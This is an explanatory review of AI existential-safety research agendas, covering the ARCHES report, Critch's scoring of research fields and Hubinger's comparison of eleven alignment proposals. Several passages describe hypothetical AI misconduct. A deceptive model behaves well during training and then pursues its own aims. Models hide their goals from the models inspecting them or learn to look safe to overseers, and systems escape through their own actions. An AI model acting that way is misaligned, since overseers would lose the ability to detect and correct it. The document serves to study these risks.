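| Type | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | No single team is responsible for the system | Trusted assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
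| 1b. Unrecognised prepotence | The team does not see that nobody will be able to stop the system | A theory for recognising prepotence |
| 1c. Unrecognised misalignment | The team knows that the system is prepotent but wrongly thinks people will survive it | Methods for aligning systems and detecting deception |
| 1d. Involuntary deployment | The team knows the danger, but the system gets out by accident, theft or its own actions | Security and controls on later use |
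| 1e. Voluntary deployment | The team releases it out of indifference, malice or confusion | Keeping powerful AI away from such people |
| 2a. Unsafe races | Competing teams cut back on safety | Weaker incentives to take risks |
| 2b. Economic displacement | People lose their bargaining power to machines | Ways to keep people economically relevant |
| 2c. Enfeeblement | People who rely on AI lose physical or mental abilities | Monitoring of literacy, attention and health |
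| 2d. Impaired discussion | Alarmism, party politics, secrecy or an air of science fiction stops people from discussing the risk well | Checks on whether researchers feel free to speak |

The first five types cover every case, because each question about the developers divides the cases left over from the previous questions. The list of social conditions is open-ended. None of the twenty-nine directions addresses impaired discussion, which ARCHES leaves to social scientists.

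Uncoordinated development is the least familiar of the five. Suppose one group runs an AI system that manages machine learning projects and lacks only one ability it needs to become prepotent. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system finds the algorithm online. Since neither group built a prepotent system, neither made one safe. Critch and Krueger compare the steady release of such components to pollution. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a LessWrong page of short comments on ARCHES, a reader asked whether anyone could judge what the components might produce together without knowing how to build the dangerous system, which is the knowledge the assessors would be trying to contain.

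A system already in use could also become unsurvivable without changing, for example if a war destroyed much of humanity's ability to control or withstand it.

Economic displacement shows why ARCHES avoids assuming a single agent, since it could lead to catastrophe without anyone deciding to deploy a dangerous system. In the report's scenario, idealists set up companies that run without people, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more transparent. Similar companies spread to mining, oil and manufacturing, until they can trade with one another and expand without human workers or customers. People then have nothing to bargain with, like the horses in the 2014 survey, and the companies' waste or use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable.

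### From one human and one AI to many of both

Critch and Krueger prefer "delegation" to "alignment" because the meaning of alignment is fairly clear for one system and one person, but much less clear for several people who want different things or several systems that are each aligned with a different owner. In their labels, the number of humans comes first, so "single/multi" means one human and several AI systems. An institution can count as a single human if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one.

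Successful delegation requires three abilities, which ARCHES illustrates with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice has to understand roughly how Bob works and what he can do (comprehension), explain what she wants (instruction), and be able to cancel his computer access or dismiss him if he starts to behave erratically (control). Shutting down a machine is in a sense an instruction too, but ARCHES treats it separately because it has to override all the others.

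Future governments might manage the step from one system to many without any technical preparation. ARCHES cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of success. Countries signed it in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage, which is quick for a treaty but would be far too slow in a hard takeoff. The report's example of failure is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading programs of competing firms interacted in ways nobody had planned. ARCHES doesn't predict which example the future will resemble, and concludes only that it would be wise to study the many-to-many case in technical detail before anyone needs the answers.

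The most useful distinction in ARCHES is between the benefits of research and the benefits of deployment. Work on single/single delegation helps researchers understand the harder cases, which involve multiple stakeholders or multiple AI systems. But if a company sells a reliable single/single system, thousands of copies may soon be interacting on behalf of rival owners, and the same progress could do harm.

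| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one AI | 1. Transparency and explainability; 2. Calibrated confidence reports; 3. Formal verification for machine learning; 4. AI-assisted deliberation; 5. Predictive models of bounded rationality | 6. Preference learning; 7. Human belief inference; 8. Human cognitive models | 9. Generalizable shutdown and handoff; 10. Corrigibility; 11. Deference to humans; 12. Generative models of open-source equilibria |
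| One human, many AIs | 13. Rigorous coordination models; 14. Interpretable machine language; 15. Relationship taxonomy and detection; 16. Interpretable hierarchical reporting | 17. Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning; 18. Purpose inheritance; 19. Human-compatible ethics learning; 20. Self-indication uncertainty | No new direction; extends 9 to 11 |
| Many humans, one AI | 21. Privacy for operating committees | 22. Modelling committee deliberation; 23. Moderating belief disagreements; 24. Resolving planning disagreements | 25. Shareable execution control |
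| Many humans, many AIs | 26. Capacity oversight criteria | 27. Social contract learning | 28. Reimplementation security; 29. Human-compatible equilibria |

The direction called open-source equilibria concerns how agents behave when they can inspect one another's inner workings. Purpose inheritance means that any systems an AI creates continue to serve the original AI's purpose. A system with self-indication uncertainty allows for the possibility that it is a copy running in a test or on a hacker's computer. Regulators would use capacity oversight criteria to identify what a group needs to build prepotent AI, and so whom to audit.

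ARCHES lists twelve directions for one human and one AI and only four for many humans and many AIs, although it says research had concentrated too much on the former. This is partly because it lists each direction under the first category where it is useful, but the imbalance still suggests that there was little to build on for many humans and many AIs.

### Formal verification, for one human and one AI

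Nobody would want to find out by experiment whether an AI system will overthrow society. Critch and Krueger compare the developer to an investment firm that wants a signed contract before it hands over money, even if a start-up points out that nobody has ever swindled the firm. Engineers likewise test the parts of a bridge and use physics to calculate what the whole bridge can bear.

ARCHES cites the proofs about small neural networks by Katz and others, which the 2018 review had also described, and some newer tools. Dvijotham and others had found a way to calculate limits on how a network responds to slight disturbances of its input. Selsam and others had built Certigrad, a training system with computer-checkable proofs of its properties, which ran about as well as Google's TensorFlow. Other researchers were reducing the amount of software that people have to trust when they check such proofs.

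This direction could backfire if researchers published all their tests. Suppose a regulator has ten safety tests, each for a different fault. If the developers have all ten, they can keep adjusting their system until it passes, and a perfect score is then little evidence that the system is free of other faults. If the regulator keeps three tests secret and the system passes those too, the developers have probably been careful in general. Critch and Krueger therefore recommend withholding some criteria from the designers of any very high-stakes system. Someone outside the company would have to keep those criteria secret, and a hidden test loses much of its value once the developers learn why their system failed it.

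### Oversight and shutdown, for one human and many AIs

One person cannot check every decision made by a large hierarchy of AI systems. In hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, each subsystem asks a person or another subsystem for help when it lacks information. Critch and Krueger cite the preference-based training of Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent can ask for comparisons where it is least certain. They also cite a 2016 study by Krueger and others of agents that ask questions when the answers should improve their behaviour.

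If a thousand subsystems each make a hundred decisions a day and refer one in a thousand to their supervisor, she gets a hundred questions a day, which is manageable. But a subsystem that is confidently wrong will not refer its decision to her. The scheme therefore depends on the second direction, calibrated confidence reports, under which about 90 per cent of the statements a system rates as 90 per cent likely should turn out to be true. The supervision must also be good enough to overcome the subsystems' tendency to find loopholes in her judgement.

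Shutting down such a hierarchy is harder than shutting down one machine, and even one machine can be dangerous to stop abruptly. ARCHES compares an abrupt shutdown to a key employee leaving a company without warning, so that others have to take over her duties from whatever notes exist. A self-driving car that hands control to its driver has to allow for the driver's reaction time.

Shutdown procedures that are safe for each system alone can be unsafe when many systems use them. One doctor can take the day off, but a hospital cannot function if all of them do. If every system in a hospital stops and calls for a human when it detects a fault, a single bad software update could stop them all at once. Alternatively, most systems might shut down while a few keep running without the ones that had kept them safe. A shutdown method that worked perfectly on one machine could therefore encourage a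 company to deploy thousands of machines that nobody can safely stop. If food distribution depended on those machines, switching them off might also be politically impossible.

### Resolving disagreements, for many humans and one AI

Committee members or governments that share control of a powerful system will disagree about what to do with it. They can disagree because they want different things, but also because their minds work differently. Critch and Krueger imagine one person with an excellent memory and another with a poor one. The two may remember an unwritten agreement differently, and the forgetful one may not trust the other to settle the matter. ARCHES cites research by Taber and Lodge on how motivated scepticism contributes to political disagreement, and by Griffiths and others on cultural differences that arise from inherited biases in learning. A system that proposed compromises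 might need to understand such differences to find one that people would accept.

Different beliefs sometimes make it easier to reach an agreement. Suppose two governments share a system that can carry out only one of two projects, and each is 80 per cent sure that a coming test will favour its own project. If they agree to follow the test, each expects an 80 per cent chance of getting its way, compared with 50 per cent if they toss a coin. But they cannot both be right, and the loser may want to break the agreement.

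Direction 25, shareable execution control, would make it harder for one member of a group to run an AI system alone, for example by requiring every member to enter a password. Choosing a rule for stopping the system is more difficult. If a shutdown requires everyone's consent, one member can keep a dangerous system running, but if any member can order a shutdown, each can use that power to threaten the others.

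The main danger comes from such a system's models of people. Direction 21 would let committee members discuss a system without it observing them, because they may suspect it is misaligned and fear it would act before they could switch it off. Direction 22 would teach the system to predict how committees deliberate, and a system that did this well might not need to overhear the discussion. The two directions therefore partly conflict, and Critch and Krueger offer no general rule for choosing between them.

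Human belief inference has a similar drawback. ARCHES warns that a system able to read and understand the internet could acquire the knowledge humanity has built up over centuries, and it describes the lack of usable access to this knowledge as one of the main barriers to prepotence. Developers of large language models have since lowered that barrier by training on enormous amounts of text to make better products, without needing a research programme on human beliefs.

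### Critch's scores for existing fields

ARCHES leaves readers to decide which directions matter most. Critch gave his own opinion later the same year in a LessWrong post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He gave each of ten established fields a score out of ten for how much new contributions would help to prevent extinction or something equally bad. He also scored how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from each field, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030.

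| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar situations | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
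| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

He calls the scores entirely subjective and says he made them with essentially no deference to other researchers. The three fields that involve several people all score at least 6.

The low scores for robustness and preference learning are the most surprising, since both had featured prominently in earlier catalogues and agendas. Critch argues that companies need robust products and already want to know what customers like, so they will pay for this research anyway, and extra progress would mostly help them release AI systems sooner. He extends the argument to most alignment work, which he thinks shortens the time available for negotiating treaties. He also objects to using an aligned system to police dangerous ones, because this amounts to taking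 over the world to make it safer, and he thinks it's unwise to encourage many people to try.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn while interacting, scores only 2 even though it involves multiple systems. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast machines. He saw most promise in research on getting separately trained agents to cooperate, but machines that cooperate well with each other could also exclude people.

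He values agent foundations, the kind of theory in MIRI's 2014 agenda, mostly for what it teaches. To show why the basics matter, he supposes that people delegate tasks to AI systems a million times. To be just 55 per cent sure that none of these delegations causes a catastrophe, one needs to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each, since 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55.

The high scores follow from Critch's view of how technical research can affect politics. Governments rarely demand what companies can plausibly call impossible. A company can dismiss a demand for fair or explainable AI decisions if the methods are ten years away, but much less easily if researchers have already published them. Critch therefore thought computer scientists should anticipate what the public will demand over the next ten to thirty years and show that it is feasible. He gave interpretability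 a high score mainly because countries may find it easier to agree on treaties if they can inspect one another's systems.

Critch argued for accountability by comparing technology companies with drug companies. Drug companies need certification to create synthetic viruses, and they must follow standard safety rules and submit to outside audits. In 2020 a technology company could develop a dangerous AI system in private under almost no comparable rules. Critch hoped that researchers who learned to question unaccountable products would later question unaccountable companies.

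Critch's reasoning is not fully consistent. He marks preference learning down because companies will use it to speed up their products, yet he expects them to use interpretability in the same way. ARCHES also warns that better tools for understanding AI might let engineers build more complex systems. The difference in score, 8 against 1, therefore depends almost entirely on how much one expects from treaties and public oversight.

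Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, identified much the same point of disagreement when he summarised the post. He had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from systems that don't try to do what people want at about 10 per cent, if nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future. His estimate was that low mainly because he thought companies already had strong incentives to solve it. So he might agree with Critch about those incentives, but he was much more optimistic that governance would be adequate by default. He also agreed with commenters who doubted that technical research was the best way to improve governance. Neither man had data that could settle the disagreement. The scores are best read as consequences of one view of politics, and someone who trusts governments more than companies would reverse many of them.

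### The later work on many agents

The concepts in ARCHES spread more easily than its directions. Issue 103 of Shah's newsletter recommended the report. According to a comment in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, the newsletter's summary omitted the directions because they would have made it too long and the introduction and categories seemed more important. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog essay from October 2020, praises ARCHES for distinguishing existential safety from safety in general, delegation from alignment, and prepotent AI from general intelligence or superintelligence. The essay credits Critch and Krueger for the terms, so it counts as guided, though only in its vocabulary.

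Critch continued the work on many agents. He says he formed the views in his scoring post mostly through writing ARCHES. A later post, on what he called multipolar failure, gives examples of how interactions between many people and many AI systems could end in extinction. Both posts are clearly linked to ARCHES, but they are weak evidence that the report guided the field, because Critch was developing his own ideas.

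Cooperative AI is the research programme closest to the last row of the table. It studies how AI systems and people can find arrangements that benefit all of them. Allan Dafoe and others set out its problems in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in December 2020, six months after ARCHES, but the work had started earlier. Critch's reading list includes a 2017 method for agents that take account of how other agents learn, and a 2018 study in which agents that disliked unequal rewards cooperated better. Because the programme grew out of such experiments, its similarity to ARCHES does not show that ARCHES suggested the topic.

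In 2025 Lewis Hammond and others published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which divides failures into miscoordination, where agents want the same result but get in each other's way; conflict, where they want incompatible things; and collusion, where they cooperate when people need them not to. ARCHES has a research direction on detecting such relationships between systems, but it sorts risks by what the developers knew and intended. Both schemes cover risks involving many agents but have little structure in common, which again suggests only a resemblance.

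*Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, comes closer. Jan Kulveit, Krueger and their co-authors argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on human participation. If AI gradually replaces that participation, people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. Economic displacement in ARCHES works in the same way, and there too no one decides to cause the disaster, although the later paper gives culture and the state as much weight as the economy. The resemblance is strong, and Krueger's part in both papers makes a connection likely, but a shared author doesn't establish that the idea came from ARCHES.

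## 2020: eleven complete proposals compared

ARCHES broke the problem into research directions and left open how they would combine into a safe system. Evan Hubinger's overview covered whole proposals, as the 2014 survey had, but only those for building advanced AI by machine learning. Hubinger had worked with Christiano at OpenAI before joining MIRI. He posted the overview in May 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, and later turned it into a paper.

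Hubinger thought most earlier work had focused on whether a training goal was the right one and had neglected whether the trained system would pursue it. Rohin Shah commented under the post that there was a severe lack of articles laying out even one proposal in full. Hubinger warned that he was describing his own version of each proposal, which its inventors might not endorse.

### The four criteria

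**Outer alignment** is about whether people would like the system if training worked perfectly and the system really tried to achieve the training goal. The robot that earns points for loading dirty plates fails this test, because a robot that pursued points perfectly would smear butter on clean plates to earn more.

**Inner alignment** concerns whether training produces a system that tries to achieve the goal. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a system to find its way out of mazes, and every maze has a green arrow at the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

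More varied mazes would expose this mistake. A deceptive system is harder to detect. If it had its own aims and understood that it was in training, it might behave well so that its developers would not change it, then pursue those aims after its release.

**Training competitiveness** is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the proposed training method without losing that lead. A team a year ahead could accept a safe method that took three months longer, but not one that took two years longer.

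**Performance competitiveness** is whether the finished system could do the work people want AGI to do. Hubinger includes both kinds of competitiveness because doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't reduce the danger. He wants a safe system that also reduces the risk from other systems, for example by helping with alignment research.

### The eleven proposals

Most of the proposals combine a way of training a system with a way of checking it. The checks rely on transparency tools, methods for examining what happens inside a neural network. With intermittent oversight, someone inspects the model from time to time during training. With relaxed adversarial training, an overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training pushes that estimate down.

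| Proposal | How it works | A main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Agents learn in a world that rewards honesty and cooperation; people inspect the result | They may cooperate with one another but not with people |
| 2. Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A model imitates a person who has the model's help | Deception may start between inspections |
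| 3. Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | The same, but the model also trains to pass inspection | It may learn to look safe |
| 4. Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | A model seeks the approval of a person who has the model's help | Convincing but bad answers |
| 5. Microscope AI | A model learns to predict data, and people study what it has learned | Knowledge may not replace AI agents |
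| 6. STEM AI | A model solves only scientific and technical problems and never thinks about people | It cannot help with alignment |
| 7. Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | An agent learns one task from feedback and halts in unfamiliar situations | Narrow systems may not be useful enough |
| 8. Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | AI assistants help people give feedback on harder tasks | Hard to predict what the perfected system would do |
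| 9. Debate with transparency tools | Two copies of a model argue before a human judge | The truth may not be the easiest side to defend |
| 10. Amplification with an added reward | As in 3, but the model also earns reward when its answers help the person do a task well | It may learn to trick the person |
| 11. Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | A model learns to explain a separate agent; developers then discard the agent and use the model | The agent may do harm before they discard it |

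### Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling

Seven of the eleven proposals use AI systems to help people train other AI systems. They are based on three methods, all attempts at scalable oversight.

Amplification starts with a person and a weak model. Suppose the person has to decide whether a town should build a flood barrier. She asks the model how often the river floods, what a barrier would cost and how many homes it would protect, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce her final answer directly. In the next round she can ask the improved model harder questions, and the developers train it to imitate her new answers.

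If the original model can answer only trivial questions and the person using it asks ten questions each time, the model after one round does the work of one person. After two rounds, it does the work of one person and ten helpers, or 11 people, and after three, 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 people. These figures assume perfect imitation. With unlimited data and computing power, the model would answer like an endless tree of people who consult one another. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

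Approval-based amplification changes one step by having the model try to produce the answer she will rate most highly. People can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves, so the model might become more useful. It might also learn to produce ideas that sound good but are worthless.

In a debate, a model argues against a copy of itself and earns reward for persuading a human judge. Suppose the judge wants to know whether a 500-page contract is safe to sign. The first debater claims that it is, and the second points to a clause on page 312 that lets the other party cancel without notice. The judge then has to read only that clause. If honest answers are the easiest to defend, the first debater will learn to give them, and after training the developers can simply ask for its position.

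Hubinger's additions let each debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which has no access to the later debate and so cannot adapt its answers to it. They also let each debater examine its opponent's network and show the judge any signs of deception.

Hubinger cites a theoretical result in favour of debate. If the debaters are arbitrarily strong and can cross-examine each other, they can convince a judge with limited time of the answer to any problem in a class called NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, such as 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) lines, which no judge could read. By comparison, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling are known to reach NP, the problems whose solutions a judge could check quickly. Hubinger notes that the advantage may be very small in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

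Debate has practical difficulties too. Some true positions are hard to defend because they involve many steps. The second debater has to argue for something it does not believe, so the developers cannot forbid all deception. They would also struggle to train debaters to detect a deceptive opponent without first producing deceptive models for them to practise on. Human judges are slow. At five minutes per verdict, a hundred thousand debates would take more than 8,000 hours. Another model could learn to predict the verdicts, but the debaters might then exploit its mistakes.

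Recursive reward modelling extends the preference-based training that Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017. Developers begin with tasks that people can judge unaided, such as calculating journey times or finding errors in a budget, and train an assistant on each. People then use these assistants to judge work on a harder task, such as planning a city's bus network. The people's feedback trains a reward function, and a new agent learns to maximise it. That agent can then help people judge a still harder task.

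The new agent does not imitate anyone, so it may find plans no person would think of, and it can learn strategies that take many steps. Hubinger sees a danger in both abilities. If several models in the process have goals that concern the final result, they might also compete to control it.

*A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Richard Ngo's July 2020 response, shows how similar the methods are. In each, a new model learns from a person assisted by the old model. The new model can imitate this assisted person, seek her approval, maximise a reward function that she specifies, or try to win debates against her. A reader objected that the judge in the original version of debate has no assistance. Ngo answered that the judge and one of the debaters can together be counted as the assisted person.

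### Imitative amplification on all four criteria

The second proposal in the table shows how Hubinger applies his criteria. If training worked perfectly, the model would answer as HCH would, so outer alignment depends on whether HCH, a huge tree of people, would give safe answers. Hubinger is hopeful because developers can choose and instruct the people, but he accepts that some might follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

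Inner alignment depends on the inspections. A person, helped by the previous model, must examine each new model often enough to catch deception as soon as it starts. Together they can do at least as well as the answers that the new model learned to imitate. However, the new model may surpass those answers if it finds a more compact way to produce them, and Hubinger thinks it must do so for the training to be affordable. Making the training affordable may therefore produce models more capable than their inspectors.

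A reader of Hubinger's post described how the inspections might fail all at once. A new model realises that its goals differ from the person's and decides to hide this. The person asks the previous model to help examine the new one, and while helping, the previous model realises the same about its own goals and also decides to hide it. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. The inspectors would have to recognise that a model was going to become deceptive before it had thought of doing so, which he conceded could be quite difficult.

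Hubinger hoped to avoid the problem by checking for myopia instead of deception. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the assisted person would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. It would have no reason to behave well today in order to gain power next year. When another reader asked how to verify that a model is myopic, Hubinger replied that nobody really knew yet, but he guessed that it would be easier than verifying the absence of deception.

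On training competitiveness, he expected imitation of human language to work well for tasks that mainly require thought, such as making decisions, but not for fine movements. The project could also stall if training produced models so opaque that none passed inspection. Relaxed adversarial training, the third proposal, might help because it trains the model to pass inspection. It might also prevent deception from the start, whereas occasional inspections have to catch it afterwards. But a model trained against its own inspectors may learn to hide its reasoning from them.

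Performance competitiveness depends on whether people can always divide a hard task into easier ones. If some problems require a flash of insight that people working on separate parts could not reproduce, neither HCH nor a model that imitated it could solve them.

Hubinger does not estimate how likely these conditions are to hold, here or for any other proposal.

### How the method differs from that of 2014

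Sotala and Yampolskiy also judged complete proposals, but they raised different objections to different ones. Hubinger asked the same four questions about all eleven, which gave forty-four assessments and made gaps easy to see. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey ended with a list of favourites, but Hubinger neither ranked his proposals nor recommended one. Many of his assessments ended with a condition that nobody could yet test.

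The criteria also make competitiveness explicit, which the survey considered only occasionally. The survey's main objection to oracle AI, that people would not keep it restricted, is close to a failure of performance competitiveness. Microscope AI and STEM AI face the same difficulty. Hubinger thinks microscope AI might suffice if people mostly want help with a few important decisions, because a human could make each one using what the model had learned. It would be no use for large numbers of small decisions, where paying a person is too expensive.

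Microscope AI also requires developers to tell prediction apart from planning. A model that can predict the best move for a chess player may have to search for that move itself. STEM AI might cure diseases, but it might also produce technology that makes other powerful AI easier to build but no safer. One reader doubted that STEM AI was possible, arguing that useful science requires a human perspective and that a model with one would know about people.

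Imitative amplification resembles Armstrong's chain of overseers from the 2014 survey, except that a person takes part in every inspection. Hubinger cites Christiano and others for amplification, and his forty-three references do not include the survey, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

### Objections and replies

Ngo was confused about why Hubinger had chosen these eleven, since recombining their parts would produce many more. The overview mentions four basic recursive methods (two kinds of amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate) and three kinds of check, which make twelve simple pairs. The table contains five of them. Hubinger told another reader that a full list would consist mostly of such combinations, which he had left out because they would add little, and that other people would also have their own versions. By the end of June he had published another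 proposal, *AI safety via market making*.

Ngo preferred to describe proposals by six characteristics, including how much they depend on human supervision, on competition between AI systems and on people's ability to interpret neural networks. He also suggested assessing separately how much a proposal helps if certain assumptions about AGI hold and how likely those assumptions are. This would let researchers specialise in one possible future without having to claim that their method works in all of them.

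Another complaint was that the proposals were too similar. One reader counted at least eight that relied on some kind of recursive supervision. This agreement among researchers could be a good sign, but it would leave the field with fewer alternatives if the idea failed.

Another reader graded the proposals on two criteria of his own: how much each would help someone take over the world, and how far he would trust the system in unfamiliar situations. Microscope AI got the highest grade for trust and the lowest for power, and no proposal got a high grade for both. Someone asked why narrow reward modelling had scored better on trust than most of the recursive methods, although it included fewer safety checks. The grader replied that recursion was more trouble than it was worth, but admitted that he could be hopeful about narrow reward modelling partly because it still required unsolved advances.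 Any comparison of unfinished proposals is biased towards the less detailed ones, because a detailed plan gives critics more to attack.

Commenters also disagreed about dividing competitiveness into two parts. One argued that if longer training always improves a system, poor performance only means that the system needs more training. Another answered that most training methods stop producing improvements at some point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, keeps the distinction but renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

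The split into inner and outer alignment drew more fundamental doubts. Hubinger suspected that microscope AI fails on outer alignment, because a perfect predictor might contain the manipulative simulated agents that Christiano had warned about. A reader thought this was an inner alignment failure, since the developers had wanted a predictor and got something else. Hubinger replied that he judged a goal by what perfect performance would look like, so if perfect prediction is harmful, the goal is at fault.

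This answer is consistent, but it makes outer alignment depend on a system that nobody could build. Shah pointed out that for almost any training goal, the best possible strategy is arguably to hack the program that measures success. If hacking counts as perfect performance, hardly any goal would pass Hubinger's test, however well it worked in practice.

Alex Turner, whom Hubinger thanks for comments, later rejected the underlying strategy of expressing what people want in a training goal and then making an AI care only about that goal, as CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) reports. He thought each step added a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Parents, for instance, can use praise to teach a child honesty without wanting the child to care only about praise. If AI training can work the same way, a system might turn out well even though its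 training goal would fail the test for outer alignment. The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" would still be useful for describing how a system went wrong.

None of the four criteria covers misuse, and nobody raised this in the comments. The outer alignment criterion is whether "we" would like the system, without specifying who "we" are. A system that faithfully served a dictator could therefore satisfy its developers on all four criteria.

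## 2020 to 2026: who cited the catalogues and what later surveys kept

### Citation counts

Crossref, where publishers register articles and their reference lists, had recorded 59 works citing the conference version of the 2018 review by May 2026. PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, showed 12 citations for the 2014 survey in February 2025. The two services cover different literature, so their counts aren't directly comparable. ARCHES came out as a preprint, so an index built from publishers' records is a poor guide to its use.

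Citation counts also depend on which version people cite. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, cite the longer online version of the 2018 review, so a count for the conference version can miss such references. The 2014 survey exists as a technical report, a journal article and two book chapters. The corrigendum by Sotala and Yampolskiy also has its own record, which by 2021 listed a citing work by Alexey Turchin and others.

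Some citations came from the catalogue writers or their collaborators. In 2019 the journal's cover sheet for Sotala and Yampolskiy listed three recent citing works. Yampolskiy had written one, and James Babcock, who had co-written guidelines on containing AI with him, was first author of another.

Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed researchers to estimate how often a cited work shapes a core part of the paper citing it. At their rates for little-cited and much-cited works, the conference version, with 59 citations, would have shaped a core part of roughly four to nine papers. The true number may be lower, since people often cite a literature review just to introduce a subject.

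### What citing authors used

Six works that cite or discuss a catalogue show the range of uses. One is *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a LessWrong post that explains ARCHES. The six were chosen because they were easy to find, not at random, and several come from the small community that produced the catalogues.

| Citing work | Catalogue | What it took |
|---|---|---|
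| Everitt and colleagues | 2014 survey | A pointer to earlier work and to more on policy |
| Juric and colleagues | 2014 survey | Regulating AI research |
| Juric and colleagues | 2018 review | Learning rewards from people; overriding dangerous actions |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | 2018 review | An example of landmark work |
| *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* | ARCHES | Vocabulary |
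| *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* | ARCHES | The whole report, in outline |
| Critch | ARCHES | Views he had formed while writing it |

Only Juric and colleagues, at the University of Zagreb, cite a catalogue by other people for particular responses to the risk. By the test used for the four grades, the catalogues guided those recommendations, though each recommendation is only a sentence or two long. The Zagreb group calls regulating research a possible long-term approach, provided that it doesn't restrict scientific progress. Sotala and Yampolskiy had favoured regulation, but several of the schemes they described would restrict research on purpose, so the group seems to have borrowed little more than the topic.

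For other ideas, Juric and colleagues cite more detailed sources. They credit corrigibility to MIRI's 2014 agenda and containment to the guidelines by Babcock and Yampolskiy, although both catalogues also discuss containment. They took their main headings from a DeepMind blog post, which divides technical safety into specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in use).

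### Two counts of the field in 2020

Juric and colleagues wanted to add numbers to the 2018 review, which they describe as "enumerative and descriptive". On 26 January 2020 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted their search terms in Scopus until about 90 per cent of the sampled results were relevant, then used the same terms in the other two. Conference papers made up 48 per cent of the documents and journal articles 40 per cent.

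Research activity had risen markedly since 2015, mostly through work on interpretability and explainable AI. Work on AI policy was negligible until 2018. Interruptibility and reward hacking received little attention, although both were important topics in the catalogues.

The search terms partly explain this ranking. To count towards explainability, a document had to contain "explainable" and a term such as "machine learning". To count towards interruptibility, it had to contain "AI", "risk", and either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility". A paper about an agent that resists its off switch would not count if it used other terms for the problem. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical articles than any other journal (249), which suggests that much of the total was applied machine learning unrelated to AGI.

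The 90 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many relevant papers the searches missed. Suppose a search returns 100 papers, 90 of them relevant, but misses another 900 relevant papers that use different terms. It has found only about 9 per cent of the relevant literature. Juric and colleagues did not search for confinement or oracle AI, so their numbers can't show whether those categories grew or shrank.

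They concluded that value alignment was the most important subject for the long term. This was their own judgement, since the counts measure how much people published, not how useful it was. They also noted that much interesting work appeared only in preprints, blog posts and comments, which they thought made people more likely to reinvent one another's ideas. If so, many resemblances between the catalogues and later work are probably coincidences rather than signs of influence.

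The second count is a by-product of Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), a database of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI) made to help donors. They aimed to include everything that seventeen organisations with an interest in safety had produced in a traditional format since 2016, which came to about 360 items. They also included about 570 other items, a partial selection of blog posts, older papers, work from elsewhere and similar material. They found items mainly by writing to the organisations and checking the references of review articles, so a paper cited in a review could come to donors' attention even if no researcher had used it.

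| Technical safety papers in traditional formats | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From the seventeen organisations | 73 | 50 |
| From all organisations | 92 | 82 |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall. The pandemic might have caused it, but conference papers on strategy and governance increased over the same period. Papers from 2020 were also harder to find, and including blog posts reversed the trend. Riedel and Deibel warned against drawing strong conclusions, and said that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper.

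A machine learning researcher objected in the comments that the database favoured safety organisations. It included one robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but left out another by the same first author, from the same year, with four times as many citations. He also thought the database would have included the main early papers on verifying neural networks if MIRI had produced them. Riedel replied that he would rather drop the borderline DeepMind papers than add all the similar ones, because he couldn't judge technical work outside the obvious places.

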